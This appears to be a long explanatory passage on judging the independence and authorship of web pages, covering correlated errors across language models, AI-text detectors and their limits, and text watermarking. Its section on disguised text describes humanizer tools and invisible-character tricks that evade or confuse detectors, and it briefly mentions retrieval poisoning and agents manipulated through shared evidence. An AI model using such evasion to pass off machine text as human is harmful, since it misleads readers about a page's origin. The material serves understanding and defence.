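Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), give a stricter account of what makes witnesses independent. In their example of a murder inquiry, one source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that means little if the sources had a chance to confer, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it.

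On this account, an independent source learns about a fact only by observing it. Neither other sources' reports nor the facts behind those reports influence what it says. Formally, once we know whether a source's claim is true, learning what other sources report doesn't change the probability that the source makes that claim. A page that calls a dehumidifier "ideal for basements" because a magazine measured high output fails this condition, even though the magazine never mentioned basements.

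However, more independence is not always better. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), Bovens and Hartmann consider an experimenter who does not know whether an instrument is perfectly reliable or gives random answers. If the instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and a random instrument gives a positive result 10% of the time, then in their model two positive results from separate instruments have a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, while two from the same instrument have a ratio of about 12. The repeated result is stronger evidence because a random instrument would rarely give two positive results, so the repetition suggests that the instrument works.

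This result would favor asking the same chatbot again only if unreliable sources answer at random. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) treats them as systematically biased and largely restores the advantage of varied evidence, with some exceptions when sources are partly independent. If an unreliable instrument in the example always repeats its first answer, two results from it have a ratio of only 2.1, compared with 4.5 for two separate instruments. A language model that learned something false in training will tend to repeat it, so it is probably better described as biased than as random.

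### The effective number of sources

Most groups of pages are neither fully independent nor exact copies. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry the same weight. For $n$ sources whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ comes from averaging. The average of $n$ independent estimates has $1/n$ of the error variance of a single estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance falls only to $(1+(n-1)r)/n$ of the original, the same as averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič credit the formula to Kish (1965) in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

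Ten pages whose errors correlate at $r=0.6$ count as about 1.6 independent pages. A hundred count as 1.66, and the total can never exceed $1/r$, or about 1.67. After the first few pages, an agent gains much more from one page with different errors than from more pages of the same kind. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies this to families of related models, where a family whose errors are almost perfectly correlated contributes about one effective vote, however large it is.

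Raising the likelihood ratio of one page to the power $n_{\text{eff}}$ gives a rough estimate of the combined likelihood ratio. In the copying example, the correlation is 0.9 and the effective number is 1.05, so the estimate is $4^{1.05}$, or about 4.3, which is close to the exact answer.

The shortcut is less dependable for larger groups, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose ten pages agree, each is right 80% of the time, and $r=0.6$. If there is a 60% chance that all ten copied one source, and otherwise none did, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4.4. If each page instead has a separate 77% chance of copying a common source, the correlation is the same but the ratio is 18, because at least one page would usually disagree if the claim were false. The shortcut gives 8.7. All three ratios are far below the roughly one million that ten independent pages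 would give.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give a similar warning in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* about language models that judge other models' answers. They use the formula to summarise lost information, but say it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their tests, errors concentrated in a small group of judges could lower the measured correlation while making majority decisions less reliable.

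### How often different models make the same mistake

If the five chatbot-written lists came from five different companies' models, they would be more independent than five answers from one model. How much more depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

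Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the 71-model leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than company. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

Random choice is a lenient baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter one that preserved each model's habits in choosing wrong options. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with the 31% expected under this baseline. The difference is still large, but it comes from only 15 questions.

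*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that when an open-weight model's repeated answers agree on something false, they agree about as much as the model's general preference among the answers would predict, with no extra dependence between attempts. The cause of the agreement matters little to a reader of web pages. If a model prefers a wrong answer, many pages written with it will contain that answer, and their agreement will still be misleading.

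Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this effect with numerical estimates. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for rough calculation, and collected 2.51 million answers. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers were therefore worth 1.1 independent answers if they came from one model and about 1.65 if they came from different ones. The correlation arose because each question biased all the attempts in the same direction. The remaining random errors on any given question were independent.

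When the models could read each other's answers and revise their own, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Some of the shared error could come from mistakes in the answer key, though removing the suspect questions made little difference.

Stronger models still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the correlation was only 0.21. A judge that is right 92% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 11.5, so three independent judges that agreed would give a combined ratio of about 1,500. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth only about 1.41 independent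 ones, and by the shortcut their combined ratio is roughly 31, which is still good evidence, though most of it comes from the first judge.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because the human figures come from earlier research and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

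| Answers | Correlation of errors | Ten would count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, numerical estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Three companies' models, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Different models, numerical estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Three leading models, judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
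| Ten judges from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

These correlations also limit how much voting helps. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show mathematically that shared errors can keep the error rate above a minimum, however many voters are added. Using 174,384 votes by 28 models, they also predicted committees' losses much better by accounting for shared errors than by assuming independence.

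Other results are more encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on only six of 198 questions. The error rate among unanimous answers also depends on how often the panel was unanimous. The study judged that two of the six were not genuine shared errors and excluded them. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as a standard way of reporting a chemical quantity. Hossain's team found that leading and small models shared few errors with each other. Combining eleven of them raised the effective number to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate.

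Models also converge on questions that have no right answer. When *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models choose among equally valid options, "oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Five chatbots that recommend the same dehumidifier may therefore share a habit of naming a familiar brand, and that habit has little to do with how much water the machine removes.

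All these experiments measured models' answers, so they don't directly show how correlated web pages are. Site owners use different prompts and sometimes correct the output, which should lower the correlation. Retrieval can raise it, as in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), where three companies' models read uniformly false documents and agreed almost completely on wrong answers. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) points out that agents whose conclusions rest on the same evidence can also seem to confirm each other independently. A builder who doesn't know where a set of machine-written pages came from could reasonably start with a correlation of about 0.6 and lower it when a page contains its own measurements. Some algorithms also use the pages themselves to estimate reliability and copying.

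### When polished writing becomes cheap

A long, well-organised article used to be some evidence that its author had taken trouble over it. Someone who had tested six dehumidifiers already had most of the material for a 3,000-word guide, while someone who had tested none had to spend days making it up or piecing it together. Because the guide took less work for an informed writer, its existence suggested that the writer was informed.

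Suppose that before chatbots, 60% of publishers who had researched a subject properly produced a long, polished guide, compared with only 15% of those who hadn't. A polished guide had a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of proper research. If chatbots raise those shares to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06. The guides may be better written than before, but their polish barely helps an agent tell the two kinds of publisher apart.

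Test results on a page aren't automatically good evidence, because a chatbot can invent in seconds a table that would take a week of running a dehumidifier to produce. A useful signal has to be hard or risky to fake, such as a magazine's reputation with paying subscribers, or a described test that a competitor could repeat and expose as false.

One reply is that fluency was always a weak guide to truth. Goldman calls inferring expertise from how well someone argues "a very delicate matter". He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people can sell it at high prices, and gives the examples of sophists in ancient Greece and expert witnesses in adversarial courts. The web had such a market long before ChatGPT, because any company could pay a freelancer to write a testimonial.

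An agent loses little evidence when a chatbot writes a product review, because sellers could always pay for good prose. It loses more with pages that nobody had a commercial reason to write, such as a hobbyist's long guide to repairing an old compressor. The length of such a guide used to show that someone had spent time on the subject, but a chatbot can now produce the same guide in a minute. A doctor whose notes are sound but clumsily written benefits from the change, because a chatbot can fix the sentences and readers who judge by polish will no longer mark the observations down.

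## Tests of AI-text detectors

Polished prose no longer distinguishes a researched guide from one written by a chatbot, but word choice still might. In tests from 2026, the best commercial detectors almost never flagged text written without AI, and they caught nearly everything a model wrote from a plain request. They are much less useful for pages that a person and a model wrote together, such as the doctor's notes polished by a model, and for pages that somebody has disguised.

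### Word probabilities and trained classifiers

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and one family of detectors works directly from these probabilities. If a text has $n$ words and the model gave word $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the text's perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots favour probable words, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than a person's.

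Perplexity alone is a poor test because it also depends on the subject. A repair guide for an obscure compressor contains surprising words whoever wrote it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector, Binoculars, that corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It compares the text's perplexity with its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to the other. A low ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

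Fast-DetectGPT builds on DetectGPT, an older method that changes a few words in a document and measures how far the document's probability under a language model drops. The drop tends to be larger for machine text, because its original wording was already probable under the model. According to *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), Fast-DetectGPT computes the same measure in a single pass through the model.

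Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from AI text using labelled examples. Pangram's developers train a neural network on human and AI documents, then add progressively harder examples to the training set, a step the *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) calls hard negative mining. GPTZero is also a trained detector, but the research group Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the text's predictability varies. A person might follow three plain sentences with a very odd one, while a chatbot's prose is usually more even.

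In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a model has edited a text, rather than giving a yes or no. They score how much each human text changed when a model edited it, using measures of similarity between the two versions. They then train a model to predict that score from the edited version alone, because a reader of a web page never sees the original. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word, and its totals for whole texts agree closely with those of EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94).

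A detector's score is not necessarily a probability. Pangram 3.3 returns a number between 0 and 1. In its model card, *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) define scores from 0.5 to 0.75 as "moderately AI-assisted", so an agent would be wrong to read 0.6 as a 60% chance of machine authorship. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a student essay labelled "98% AI-generated". The 98% could be a probability, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a rank within some reference collection.

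### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the more similar human and machine text are, the lower the limit on how well any detector can perform.

The performance measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

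The measure of difference is total variation, or TV. If a machine produces text $x$ with probability $M(x)$ and people produce it with probability $H(x)$, then

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x\left|M(x)-H(x)\right|$$

TV is 0 when both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both. It is also the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that a single rule flags. A detector's detection rate therefore cannot exceed its false-positive rate plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging this ceiling gives

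$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most $0.5+0.2-0.02=0.68$. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Sadasivan's team argued that TV could shrink as models improve, which would make detection harder. The theorem does not show how large TV is today, but testing a good detector gives a minimum, because its detection rate minus its false-positive rate cannot exceed TV. In an October 2026 comparison, Pangram 4 caught 97.3% of machine documents and flagged 0.3% of human ones. TV for those documents was therefore about 0.97 or more, and the theorem allows nearly perfect detection at that level.

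Some older models are harder to detect than more capable ones. In Shill and Nandi's tests, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT but only 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model. Older base models, which have no chat training, were generally the hardest to detect. This is probably because chat training gives a model a recognisable style, whereas a base model continues a text in the style the text already has.

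Detectors miss more AI text when a model imitates a particular person. Epoch AI had three leading models write 297 passages in the style of known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed between 24% and 29% of the scientific passages. When the models wrote on the same topics without being asked to imitate anyone, no detector missed more than two of 297 passages.

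Human writing also has no single distribution. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist on a fifteenth draft do not produce samples from one stable source, so a large TV between one group's writing and one model's output may not carry over to other groups. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that a developer can query AI systems for as much sample text as needed but cannot sample every kind of human writer in the same way.

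### Judging a site instead of a page

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit for a single text but reply that a reader often has many texts from the same source. Their example is a Twitter account that might be a bot. One post may be too short to judge, but the account has hundreds. If the posts are independent, the TV between whole collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, even if the TV for a single post is only 0.1. To reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ when the TV for one text is $\delta$, the number of texts required grows in proportion to

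$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the difference between human and machine text therefore means collecting four times as much of it.

A weak detector that flags 60% of machine-written pages and 40% of human-written ones is right about a single page 60% of the time. If an agent runs it on 15 pages from one site, the majority result is right about the site 79% of the time. With 101 pages, the majority result is right 98% of the time. The method described earlier, in which He and Govindan classify sites from 15 pages each, uses the same principle.

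These figures assume that the detector's mistakes on different pages are unrelated. If one person writes a whole site in plain, regular English that resembles a chatbot's, the detector may be wrong about every page. Checking more pages corrects chance errors but not a bias against one writer's style. By the formula for the effective number of sources, 15 pages with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.9 independent ones.

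A site-level result is also useful only if the site is a single source. A dehumidifier site that one company filled with articles in a month probably qualifies, but a forum or a research archive does not, because a result for the whole site is weak evidence about any one author. If the site is a single source, the agent can use the result as the base rate for its other pages instead of testing each one. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 charges $0.05 per 100 words, so testing 25 pages of 1,000 words each would cost $12.50.

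### Errors on unedited text

*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4 caught 97.3% of AI documents with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, averaged over 19 sets of documents that were either fully human or fully AI. EditLens, the strongest existing detector that anyone can download, caught 81.8% with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Pangram gave the project research credits, and Mohit Iyyer, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote *EditLens* with Pangram staff, but other tests support the same conclusion.

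The best evidence on false positives for web pages comes from pages published before ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged two, or about 0.01%. Open Pangram, the free detector they used to estimate the prevalence of AI text, had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 7.9%. A builder who installs the free version would therefore not get Pangram 4's low false positive rate. Both detectors do worse in languages other than English. Pangram 4 detected 71% of non-English AI text, about twice the share that Open Pangram detected.

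Smaller tests are consistent with this, but their perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Allaham and Diakopoulos gave Pangram and GPTZero 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. With only 200 texts of each kind, the true error rate on either kind could still be as high as about 1.5%. Neither detector wrongly flagged any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, which lowers the upper limit for false positives to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because 99 authors supplied five passages each. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the same passages, 16 of which were fiction.

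Some detectors are far worse than others at recognizing human writing. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test on ten articles that the Guild had published between 2020 and 2022. Sidekicker labelled all ten as mostly AI-generated, while Pangram and Grammarly identified all ten as human-written.

Free detectors based on word probabilities have not lived up to early reports. The Mozilla Foundation quotes the original claim that Binoculars detects over 90% of AI text with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but in Shill and Nandi's test it caught 74% with a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), models rewrote press releases and speeches from US federal agencies in typical chatbot prose. On rewrites by 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs below 0.4, so they usually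 rated the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. A general-purpose decision model, asked who had produced each text, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.94 across all the rewrites. But at its ordinary threshold it also called 24% of the human originals AI, so an agent shouldn't act on a model's answer alone.

Accuracy also depends on the length and type of text. Commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words in an audit by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, according to Chicago Booth. In Shill and Nandi's test, a classifier called RADAR wrongly flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Search snippets are often about that short, so an agent needs to open a page before testing its wording. Pangram also warns in its model card that false positives are more likely on lists, instructions, technical manuals and templated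 text, and a product page may contain little else.

### Non-native writers and edited drafts

Early detectors were badly biased against people writing in a second language. In a 2023 study that Schnell describes, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. Writers with a smaller vocabulary use more predictable words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

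This bias seems avoidable. Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions exam and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Masrour's team reports in its model card that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of Liang's 91 essays as AI-written. New essays would be a better test, however, because Liang's have been public for years and the team cautions in the same model card that developers can easily train on a public benchmark.

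Light editing by a model is now the larger problem for human writers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. Of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 49%.

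These flags may not be mistakes. The instructions called for some rewriting and did not limit the model to grammar, so many of the words may have been Gemini's. But a newer detector also reacts to smaller changes. In one set of student essays that Rajendhran's team used, Pangram 4 flagged 55% after a model made only minor corrections, and 94% after a model rewrote the essays while keeping their content. If a doctor has a model tidy up some notes, an agent should expect a detector to flag them, and the flag would be no reason to doubt the doctor's observations.

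A detector's bias is also hard to separate from real differences in AI use. Pangram flagged 27% of unmodified theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2% of those in chemistry. Much of the difference probably comes from authors who used a model, since Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from a decade earlier. But abstracts with longer and more academic words also scored higher, so some of the difference could be bias against theologians.

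AI-edited text is hard to detect partly because different models leave different traces. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) reports this result, though a few words still stand out. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the paper's AI-edited texts as in its human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent. An agent could learn to look for such words, but it would then wrongly flag a careful human writer who likes "notably".

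### Disguised text

"Humanizers" are commercial tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors will classify it as human-written. After Karr's team ran its AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through one, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged no more than 4% of them. The detectors were therefore far more likely to flag an honest author who used a model to improve some sentences than someone who generated the whole abstract and paid to disguise it.

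That result may already be out of date. Pangram says version 4 has a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 humanizers, according to The Decoder. Rajendhran's team found some support for this: humanizers and other attempts at evasion lowered Pangram 4's detection rate by an average of only 4.9 percentage points. Wang's data from October 2026 also cover the company whose tool defeated the detectors in Karr's test. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average human probability of just 13%, while the most successful of the 11 tools compared averaged 96%. Detectors and humanizers both change every few months, and an agent can't know which version of a humanizer a publisher used.

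Humanizers can also damage the evidence on a page. Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether numbers, names and quotations survived the rewriting. Each of the 11 tools altered at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of these changes were harmless edits to sample phrases in quotation marks. When the researchers counted only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. Only 20 documents per tool contained a checkable detail, so the figures for individual tools are rough. If a tool changes "20 litres a day" to "25 litres a day", the page now contains a false measurement and is less likely to be flagged as AI-written.

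Some alterations make detectors more likely to flag a text, even when a human wrote it. Shill and Nandi applied the same changes to human and machine documents and compared nine detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of clean human text. When the human documents contained invisible characters, a detector based on simple word probabilities flagged 98% of them in one collection and all 1,440 in another. Binoculars, another detector, flagged 62% and 31%. Earlier studies had usually altered only the machine text, so they would have recorded some of these failures as improvements.

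Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the human-written documents that contained invisible characters when it used a small language model. With the larger models that its developers recommend, it was more accurate on clean documents but flagged 99.9% of the human-written documents with invisible characters.

Cleaning the text reverses most of this damage. When Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, the 98% rate fell back to 1%. Replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets and collapsing extra spaces also restored most of the lost accuracy. Web pages can contain odd characters for innocent reasons such as layout, so an agent should clean the text before any test. Cleaning does not help when someone has changed the words themselves. Such changes cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, although they did not lead it to falsely accuse more human writers.

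### Detecting who supplied the ideas

In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and an editor at the newspaper defended the piece as a genuine opinion. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues use this dispute to introduce IdeaLens, a detector that tries to identify who supplied a document's ideas, regardless of who wrote its sentences.

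The researchers hide the sentences from the detector. A language model first reduces each document to an ordered outline, in which every item has a role, such as "event account" or "evaluation", and a short description of what the author says there. For training, another step paraphrases the outline to remove any wording left from the original. The researchers did this for a million English web documents of at least 500 words.

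Nobody has a million documents with reliable labels for who had the ideas, so the researchers used Pangram's labels for who wrote the words. In most documents, whoever wrote the words probably also had the ideas. Because the original wording is removed, IdeaLens can predict the label only from what the document says. As a control, the researchers trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

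The first test varied how much of a document's plan came from a person. The researchers had GPT-5.6 models write new versions of human-written documents from increasingly detailed instructions. At the lowest level the model received only the topic, and at the highest it received a full outline of the human document with instructions to add nothing. A model wrote every word at every level. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents at the lowest level and 6.8% at the highest, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% at the highest. IdeaLens's rate fell most when the instructions began to include what the document should say as well as how to organise it. When the outlines came from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged over 96% at every level, so longer instructions alone do not explain the drop.

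To test the reverse case, in which people write stories from an AI's ideas, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories in person. They based each one on the outline of a GPT-5.6 Sol story they had not read. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories, compared with 8% for Pangram 4 and none for ProseLens. With only 50 stories, IdeaLens's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 79%. Most of the stories it did not flag contained speculative or fantasy elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of their own, so those stories arguably did contain human ideas.

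For an agent, the source of a page's ideas may matter more than the source of its words, because it bears more directly on whether the page is independent. If a site owner reads a chatbot's dehumidifier ranking and retypes it in different words, a prose detector will pass the page, even though it is no more independent than the other lists from the same chatbot. The doctor's notes are the opposite case, since a model supplied the sentences but the observations are new. An agent would treat both more sensibly if it discounted pages by the source of their ideas rather than by their wording.

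Human ideas can still be copied or false. The two blogs that repeated the magazines' ranking would probably pass the test, and so would a manufacturer's invented claim. The test also doesn't show whether anyone checked the page, and an AI-supplied explanation that a specialist has verified may be excellent evidence.

The features the detector responds to may be as useful as its verdict. The researchers analysed 90,000 of its predictions on single outline items. Items scored as more AI-like when their details could apply to almost anything, when they gave numbers without the context needed to check them, or when they claimed more than the evidence supported. In one example, an AI review praised a speaker's "premium audio fidelity", while a human review noted that a camera's battery compartment is inaccessible when the camera is on a tripod. Human items more often included drawbacks and named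 sources that a reader could look up. An agent could look for these features directly, whoever wrote the page. The features would be less useful if publishers began asking chatbots to invent convincing drawbacks.

IdeaLens is not yet reliable enough to use alone. It detected only 51% to 79% of stories from four newer models, down from 97% for older models, while Pangram 4's detection rate did not fall. IdeaLens's outlines also vary from run to run. For documents near the decision threshold, five outlines of the same text gave the same result only about half the time. It also labels every text "human" or "AI", even when a person and an AI developed the ideas together.

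### From error rates to the meaning of a flag

The formula from the first section converts these error rates into the probability that a flagged page is machine-written. Take Pangram 4's detection rate of 97.3% and false-positive rate of 0.3%. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of $0.973/0.003$, or about 324, in favour of machine authorship. If 1% of pages of some kind are machine-written, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 3.3 to 1. In probabilities,

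$$\frac{0.01\times0.973}{0.01\times0.973+0.99\times0.003}\approx77\%$$

If 35% of pages are machine-written, a page flagged by the same detector has about a 99% chance of being machine-written. This calculation is illustrative, because the error rates come from test collections and will differ on the pages an agent retrieves.

At low base rates, the probability that a flagged page is AI-written depends heavily on which human pages are used to measure false positives. With the 0.01% false-positive rate from Visokay's old web pages, that probability is 99% even at the lower base rate. But none of those pages could contain edits by ChatGPT. Suppose a model has lightly corrected 5% of otherwise human pages, and the agent wants to treat those corrected pages as human. If Pangram 4 flags 55% of them, as it did the corrected student essays, the effective false-positive rate is about 3%.

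| Machine-written share of pages | Flags correct, 0.3% false positives | Flags correct, 0.01% false positives | Flags correct if 5% of human pages have light AI edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 99% | 25% |
| 10% | 97% | 99.9% | 78% |
| 35% | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

So on hospital or university pages, three out of four flags from a very accurate detector could still be wrong for the agent's purposes, mostly because of pages like the doctor's.

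An unflagged page is less likely to be human-written than the headline figures suggest. If 35% of pages are machine-written and a detector catches 97.3% of them, only 1.4% of unflagged pages are machine-written. If the detector misses 31% of them, as Pangram did in Allaham and Diakopoulos's check of articles from known AI sites, the share rises to about 14%.

The base rates come from detectors, which makes the calculation partly circular. Visokay's team corrected for detector error, which helps, but the correction for missed text relies on samples of known machine text. If those samples are easier to detect than the machine text that publishers post, the corrected base rate will still be too low.

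## Watermarks in generated text

A company that runs a language model can add a watermark to the text as the model writes it. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers can't see, but a program with the right key can test for it. This test can give a much firmer result than a detector that guesses authorship from style, provided that the company marked the text, the publisher left most of the wording alone, and the agent has access to the test.

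### Counting favoured words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that is simple enough to work through by hand. A model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes that step as follows:

1. The software combines a key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
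2. The generator puts part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token using the adjusted scores, and that token determines the next green list.

The bonus has a large effect only when several tokens are plausible. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If many tokens are equally probable and a quarter of them are green, the model picks a green one 71% of the time instead of 25%. But if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% after "Barack", and "Obama" is on the red list, its probability falls only to about 97%.

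A detector with the key can rebuild the green list for each position and count how many tokens are on it, without running the model. If $T$ is the number of tokens, $\gamma$ the green share of the vocabulary and $G$ the number of green tokens found, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, someone who writes 200 tokens without the key should use about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, then $z=40/6.1\approx6.5$. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one in a billion texts.

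Kirchenbauer's team suggests classifying text as watermarked when $z>4$, a threshold that unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. In a test with half the vocabulary on the green list, 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages exceeded it. Most of the passages that didn't were ones with few plausible next words, typically because the model was reproducing memorized human text.

Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 50 times contains 50 green tokens from a single coincidence. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this problem, which matters for product pages that print the same model name on every line.

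### A tournament between candidate words

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that can leave those probabilities unchanged on average.

SynthID-Text gives every possible next token a series of random scores, each 0 or 1, based on the key and the preceding tokens (four in the paper's experiments). The model draws several candidates at their normal probabilities, and the software pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score wins, with ties broken at random. The software then pairs the winners and compares their second scores, and so on until one candidate is left. Three rounds take eight candidates, though the experiments generally use 30 rounds. To test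 a text, the detector averages the scores of its tokens. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method and gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The watermark might lead to "overcast" in one context and "grey" in another, but it doesn't make either word more likely overall.

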